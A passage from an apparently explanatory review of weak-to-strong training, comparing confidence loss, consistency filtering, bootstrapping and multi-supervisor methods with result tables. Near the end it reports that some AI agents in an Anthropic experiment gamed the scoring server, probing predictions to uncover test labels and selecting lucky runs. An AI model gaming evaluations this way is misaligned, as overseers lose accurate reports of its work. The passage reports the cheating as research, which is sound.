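| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 70B | 42.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B → Llama 2 70B | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B → Llama 3 70B | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| GSM8K | Deepseek 7B → Deepseek 67B | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
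| MATH | Gemma 2B → Llama 2 70B | 10.0 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 70B | 5.8 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH | Mistral 7B → Llama 2 70B | 14.4 | 14.8 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B → Llama 3 70B | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| MATH | Deepseek 7B → Deepseek 67B | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

The second-stage scores are the best from several settings, so they are somewhat inflated. The MATH test also has only 500 problems. The Deepseek student's first-stage PGR was 120% on those problems but 99% on a larger set of 5,000. Still, the gains over naive training are large in most rows, which shows that much of the shortfall came from the labels rather than from any limit in the student.

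Four of the ten students ended at least slightly above the ceiling. One possible reason is that the ceiling model learned from the datasets' own solutions, which may suit a language model less well than solutions written by another model. This would be consistent with the Gemma experiments, where who wrote the solutions had a large effect.

A supervisor is most consistent on easy problems, so filtering strictly for consistency removes the hard ones. In the Llama 3 experiment on MATH, keeping only questions to which the supervisor gave ten identical answers lowered the average difficulty from 3.5 to 2.7 on a five-point scale. The student's accuracy fell to 22.6%, which is lower than with naive training and slightly lower than the supervisor's.

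Agreement is also less reliable on hard problems. On GSM8K, at least 88% of the answers that supervisor and student shared were correct, but on MATH, with Llama 2 7B as supervisor, only 46% were. The two models' wrong answers still mostly differed, but so few answers were right that shared mistakes made up more than half of the answers the filter kept.

### Learning from rewards based on wrong answers

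In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' 2026 experiments on competition mathematics, students improved a lot even though their supervisor was very inaccurate. One likely reason is that wrong labels do much less harm in GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the experiments, than in fine-tuning.

In GRPO, the student writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and training favours those with above-average rewards. In the roommates problem, the weak label is 15. If the student writes eight solutions and none of them ends in 15, they all receive a reward of zero, and the student learns nothing from the problem. If one solution ends in 15, only that solution receives a reward, and training makes that mistake more likely.

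A wrong label can therefore do harm only if the student already makes the same mistake some of the time. Wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, so many wrong labels will have no effect. The training data also leaves out the supervisor's reasoning, so the student can't copy its steps or style.

Yes-or-no questions offer much less protection. A student that gives the right verdict 80% of the time has an 83% chance of giving the wrong one at least once in eight attempts, and if the label is wrong, training will reward that answer.

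When a student improves under wrong rewards, training may have drawn out a useful habit it already had, such as finishing its calculations or putting the answer in the right format, rather than taught it something from the labels. Random rewards are a good control for this, because they contain no information about which answers are right. If a student improved as much with random rewards as with the supervisor's answers, the supervisor's knowledge would not explain the gain.

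### When is arithmetic safer than moral judgement?

The student is less likely to copy errors in arithmetic when it can already solve most of the problems and the supervisor's mistakes vary. Wrong answers then rarely match, which makes them hard to learn and easy to filter out. Having the student write its own solutions also helps, because this removes the supervisor's answers, faulty steps and style.

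Much of this protection depends on the problems having many possible answers and on the student already being good at mathematics, so it can fail even in mathematics. If the label is only a number, the student has no steps to check. A supervisor that misreads the same phrase in every problem teaches the student a mistaken rule, just as clearly as a supervisor that condemns every story mentioning money. When the problems are too hard for both models, even their agreement is poor evidence that an answer is right.

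Naive training doesn't always do worse on moral judgement than on mathematics. The 2025 overfitting study also includes naive training on the justice part of ETHICS. The supervisor, Qwen 1.8B, was 71.3% accurate, and its students reached 75.8% (Qwen 7B) and 77.5% (Qwen 14B), with PGRs of 38% and 42%. Both are higher than eight of the ten naive PGRs for mathematics. Filtering helped much less than it did on GSM8K and MATH, raising each student's best PGR to only about 46%. The study attributes this to a cruder measure of the supervisor's confidence, but it may also be that agreement and confidence are weaker signs of truth when there are only two possible answers.

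## Which changes to training reduce copying, and on which tasks?

No method works on every task. The confidence loss has the best evidence, because Burns and colleagues measured how often the student repeated its supervisor's errors with and without it. It works on two-answer language tasks when the student is much stronger than its supervisor. Other methods have raised accuracy on chess, reward modelling, moral judgement and chat preferences, but their developers rarely checked which errors had gone away.

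### Letting the student overrule its labels

Suppose a strong student already knows the right answer, and naive training pushes it towards the supervisor's wrong one. Giving more weight to the student's own answer should then help. For a yes-or-no question, write *f* for the student's probability of "yes", *w* for the weak label and *h* for the student's hardened prediction, which is its probability turned into a definite 0 or 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the confidence loss is

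loss = (1 − *α*) · CE(*f*, *w*) + *α* · CE(*f*, *h*)

This is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended target:

target = (1 − *α*) · *w* + *α* · *h*

If the weak label is 0.8, the hardened prediction is 0 and *α* is 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.4. The label alone would have pushed the student towards "yes", but the blended target favours "no". If the student had agreed with the label, its hardened prediction would have been 1 and the target 0.9, which is more confident than the weak label.

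Burns and colleagues raised *α* gradually from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In the example, the target moves to the "no" side once *α* passes 0.375, which happens 10% of the way through training for the largest students and 15% for the others. Until then, the weak labels mostly determine what the student learns, so the method relies on the student learning the task before the errors.

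They also chose the cutoff for hardening so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This stops the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time, but it requires knowing roughly how common each answer is. The change made little difference for most models and datasets, though it helped significantly in a few cases.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced overfitting. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the best possible point, instead of the one chosen with weak labels, would have added 15 points to PGR for naive students but only about 5 points for students trained with the confidence loss.

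Students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the supervisor less often than it answered correctly. On a task with two possible answers, this means it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. So at large gaps between supervisor and student, naive students were getting many questions wrong that they could have got right.

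The loss helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in ability, and smaller students did slightly worse with it than with naive training. It also failed on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels. In these cases the student's own answers were probably not much better than the supervisor's labels. EleutherAI's replication, which had a smaller gap between supervisor and student, also found no convincing benefit.

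The confidence loss also fails when the weak supervisor's errors are very predictable, but for a different reason. For example, when the weak label was written into the prompt, average performance gap recovered (PGR) stayed close to zero even with the confidence loss. A student that copies from the start has hardened predictions that match the weak labels, so the added loss term reinforces them.

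The balanced cutoff is practical only when there are few possible answers. Burns and colleagues also tried a variant that might suit text generation better, in which the training target is proportional to the product of the weak model's and the student's probabilities. If the weak label is 0.8 and the student's probability is 0.1, the target is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.31. This variant beat naive training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main version.

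### Limiting what the student can learn

Perhaps naive students copy because fine-tuning gives them too much freedom to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues tested several general ways to restrict it:

- penalising large weights more heavily
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- LoRA
- averaging the weights over the course of training
- training a final linear layer before the rest of the model

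None of the restrictions produced a significant improvement, although Burns and colleagues did not tune them fully. The restrictions don't distinguish between the task and the errors, so they may limit how well the student learns the task as well as how much it copies the errors. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were already poor at imitating their supervisors, and that restrictions could matter more for students that fit weak labels well.

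A more drastic limit is to show the student only a few labels. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. The largest students did about as well as with naive fine-tuning, or better, but smaller students did badly. A capable model can infer the task from five labels, but they contain very little evidence about where the supervisor goes wrong. Llama 2 70B showed the same pattern with Gemma's solutions on GSM8K. On the language tasks, however, fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally worked better than prompting.

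In another experiment, Burns and colleagues tested whether naive training destroys the student's knowledge of the right answers. They trained linear classifiers on the models' internal representations, using correct labels, and averaged the results over some of the language tasks.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the untrained strong model | 72% |
| Linear classifier on the strong model after naive training | 78% |
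| Strong model fine-tuned fully on correct labels | 82% |

Training on weak labels made it easier for a classifier to extract the right answers from the student's representations. The classifier was noticeably more accurate than the naive student's own answers, so at least some of the damage must come from how the student turns its representations into answers, not from a loss of knowledge. The classifier can't serve as a training method as it stands because it needs correct labels.

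### Smaller steps and better preparation

Naive training on chess had worked much better when supervisor and student were close in size. This suggested replacing one big step with several small ones, a method called bootstrapping. The weak supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for a still larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step.

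Training a series of larger and larger models, each supervised by the one before, could work better than training the largest model directly. Suppose the first supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and the next three models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each step recovers 40% of the gap between the current supervisor and the next ceiling, the three students solve 28%, 41% and 56% of puzzles. The overall performance gap recovered (PGR) is 61%. A single step with a PGR of 5% would bring the largest model to only 23%.

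Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The chain started from the same small supervisor, so that supervisor could be useful even though training directly on its labels gave poor results. Direct training must have taught the large students bad habits, made them forget some of their chess, or both. Burns and colleagues don't report agreement on errors for the bootstrapped students, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

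In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because naive PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened. Small gains should still compound, though. In the chess example, three steps that each recovered 10% of the gap would give an overall PGR of 19%. If reward modelling gained nothing, later steps probably recovered less than earlier ones, perhaps because the intermediate models passed on errors they had copied.

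Preparing the student before it saw any weak labels did help on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues first trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when they compared the student with a ceiling model that had received the same preparation. When they also stopped training at the best point, which can only be identified with correct labels, PGR reached 30% to 40%.

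Copied errors therefore can't fully explain the poor results of naive training on this task. The student also seems to have needed more familiarity with the material. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something about good replies from the text itself.

### Removing or discounting doubtful labels

If most of the damage comes from labels the supervisor is unsure about, giving those labels less weight should improve training. Burns and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, training only on the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80% accuracy.

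Guo and Yang measured consistency instead of confidence. They asked the supervisor each question several times, reordering the answer options on classification tasks and having GPT-4o reword the problems on GSM8K. The share of times an answer appeared became its estimated probability *p*. They then used these estimates in two ways:

- Filtering keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. Entropy is zero when all the answers match and rises as they spread out.
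- Reweighting keeps every question but multiplies the loss for each answer by e^(*p*/0.2), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the distinct answers to that question.

Suppose the supervisor answers an arithmetic problem five times and gives 6 three times and 34 twice. Each 6 gets a weight of 0.73 and each 34 gets 0.27. Five identical answers would each get a weight of 1, and five different answers would each get 0.2. Reweighting therefore reduces the influence of both minority answers and questions on which the supervisor's answers vary.

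On all four datasets, weak labels became less accurate as entropy rose, so inconsistency was a sign of error. The table gives student accuracy in percent. In each pair, the first figure comes from training on as much data as naive training uses, and the second from training on all the varied prompts the method provides.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive | Filtered | Reweighted | Ceiling |
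|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 79.0 | 67.2 | 81.3 / 76.5 | 76.4 / 79.6 | 84.2 |
| ETHICS | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 79.0 | 73.4 | 81.6 / 82.0 | 75.3 / 80.8 | 89.8 |
| ETHICS | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 79.0 | 60.5 | 80.4 / 80.9 | 70.6 / 77.8 | 86.5 |
| ETHICS | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 82.9 / 85.9 | 73.9 / 84.1 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 / 6.2 | 5.5 / 6.1 | 7.4 |
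| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 / 7.1 | 7.2 / 7.1 | 12.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 / 7.4 | 7.4 / 7.8 | 12.6 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.8 / 12.4 | 12.6 |

On ETHICS, every version beat naive training, by 2 to 20 points. This is better than the confidence-filtering results would suggest. Llama 2 7B's accuracy of 79.0% was near the top of the range where that method had stopped helping Burns and colleagues, and Mistral 7B's 89.4% was above it. One possible reason is that changing the order of the options exposes a bias towards one position, which even a confident supervisor can have. Another is that naive training had done so badly here that it left more room for improvement.

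With the same amount of data, filtering did better than reweighting in all four ETHICS pairs. But reweighting gained another 3 to 10 points with the full set of prompts, which gave the student more training and more exposure to the same scenario in different orders. A useful control would be to train on all the varied prompts without filtering or reweighting. If that worked nearly as well, variety in the prompts would explain most of the improvement, rather than the removal of doubtful labels.

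The GSM8K results are much harder to interpret. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for Llama 3 with labels from Mistral, and all the other changes were 1.6 points or less. Filtering has worked much better on arithmetic when the labels were full worked solutions and the models could solve more of the problems.

Neither method can detect an error the supervisor makes consistently. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 scenarios and wrongly condemns all 100 that mention money, whatever the order of the options. It also makes 200 other errors, all on scenarios where its answer changes with the order. Filtering might keep the 100 scenarios about money and 400 correctly labelled ones. The error rate would fall from 30% to 20%, but the wrong labels about money would rise from 10% to 20% of the training data. Reweighting would give each of these labels the maximum weight.

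Guo and Yang acknowledge that their methods may work less well if the supervisor is consistently wrong. They expect this to matter less with human supervisors, whose labels are unlikely to be entirely meaningless or incorrect. But a person who is right about most things can still be consistently wrong about one topic, and a student could easily learn that error.

### Using several supervisors

A second supervisor can reveal a consistent error if it doesn't make the same one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, trained Qwen-7B on labels from five models from different families, each with about one billion parameters. The main task was a two-answer version of SciQ. The supervisors were 68.5% to 73.1% accurate, and the ceiling was 89.8%.

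They compared three ways to combine the labels. The simplest calculates the loss for each supervisor separately and takes a weighted average. FlyingSquid, an earlier method, estimates how reliable each supervisor is from the pattern of agreement between them. In the Bayesian method, the student outputs two positive numbers, *α*₁ and *α*₂, instead of a single probability. Outputs of 9 and 1 give the first answer a 90% probability, as do 90 and 10, but the larger total expresses more certainty. For a label *k*, the main part of the loss is

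log(*α*₁ + *α*₂) − log *α*ₖ

This is ordinary cross-entropy on the resulting probability. The difference from plain averaging is an added penalty, which pulls the student's prediction towards uncertainty where it contradicts a label.

| Labels from | Method | Accuracy without confidence loss | Accuracy with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | Ordinary training | 83.2% | 84.3% |
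| All five | Averaged loss | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| All five | FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| All five | Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Without the confidence loss, training on all five supervisors produced a student with 83.2% accuracy, the same as training on the best one alone. The PGRs differ, at 0.64 for all five and 0.60 for the best one, only because Cui and colleagues average PGR over the supervisors. Using all five still avoids the risk of choosing a poor supervisor, since students of single supervisors ranged from 77.5% to 83.2% accuracy, and nobody could tell which supervisor was best without correct labels. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian method reached a PGR of 0.83.

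Cui and colleagues found that pairs of supervisors agreed on about 75% of test items, which they considered low enough for the supervisors to complement each other well. But two models that are each 71% accurate would agree on only about 59% of items if their errors were unrelated. Agreement of 75% implies that both were wrong on about 16% of items, so any two supervisors shared more than half of their errors. This could explain why adding supervisors alone helped so little on SciQ.

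The results were different on slot filling, where the model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from a spoken command. This task has many possible wrong answers, and the supervisors' outputs differed more. Averaging the loss over five supervisors gave a Llama 2 7B student a score of 0.716, compared with 0.702 for the best single supervisor and a ceiling of 0.748. The standard deviations between runs were about 0.01, so the advantage is uncertain. Adding the confidence loss lowered the averaged score to 0.694 but slightly raised the Bayesian method's, to 0.721. The study doesn't include moral or arithmetic tasks.

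### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong student on weak labels. Each copy could propose ideas, run experiments and share its findings with the others. The student's main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

On this task, with the same two small Qwen models, Anthropic's human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. At 0.97, the student makes hardly more errors than the ceiling model.

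Wen and colleagues describe in detail several of the agents' methods, whose PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.93. The examples below show how differently these methods use weak labels.

| PGR | What the method does |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Finds a pattern in the student's representations that separates the two answers, without using labels, then uses the weak labels to decide which side is which and favours training items where the two sources agree |
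| 0.78 | Estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each item and combines this with the strong model's own judgement |
| 0.75 | Keeps labels that are predictable from the strong model's representations and match those of similar items |
| 0.68 | Trains first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them |

The method with a PGR of 0.93 relies heavily on what the student already knows. It also adjusts the student until its preference stays the same when the two replies are swapped. This targets the kind of order bias that may have contributed to the failure on ETHICS.

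The method with a PGR of 0.78 uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's prediction with the supervisor's label. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. Suppose also that, on similar items, the supervisor picks B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The scores are then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for B, so the new label gives A a 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 54% chance. If the supervisor were equally likely to pick B in either case, its label would carry no information and A would stay at 70%. In principle, the method can correct even systematic errors if it can identify where they occur and the strong model is right on those items.

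Keeping the most predictable labels, as the method with a PGR of 0.75 does, is riskier. It works if correct labels follow a pattern and wrong ones look like noise. But if a supervisor condemned every scenario about money, its wrong labels would also be predictable, because they would match the labels of similar items, and the method could keep them.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, so the test set partly guided their search. Some also exploited the set-up by picking out lucky training runs, or by changing single predictions and watching the score to discover the correct labels. Anthropic disqualified the entries it identified as cheating.

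Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to tasks not used in the search, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The student had to judge whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct, a different task from solving GSM8K problems. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while most of the human-tuned baselines scored around 0.2. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

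A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced an improvement of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical account identifies the method tested as the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 remains untested at that scale. Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless both describe the method in this trial as the agents' most effective.

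Wen and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the base model's preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They had asked the model only to choose immediately between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal.
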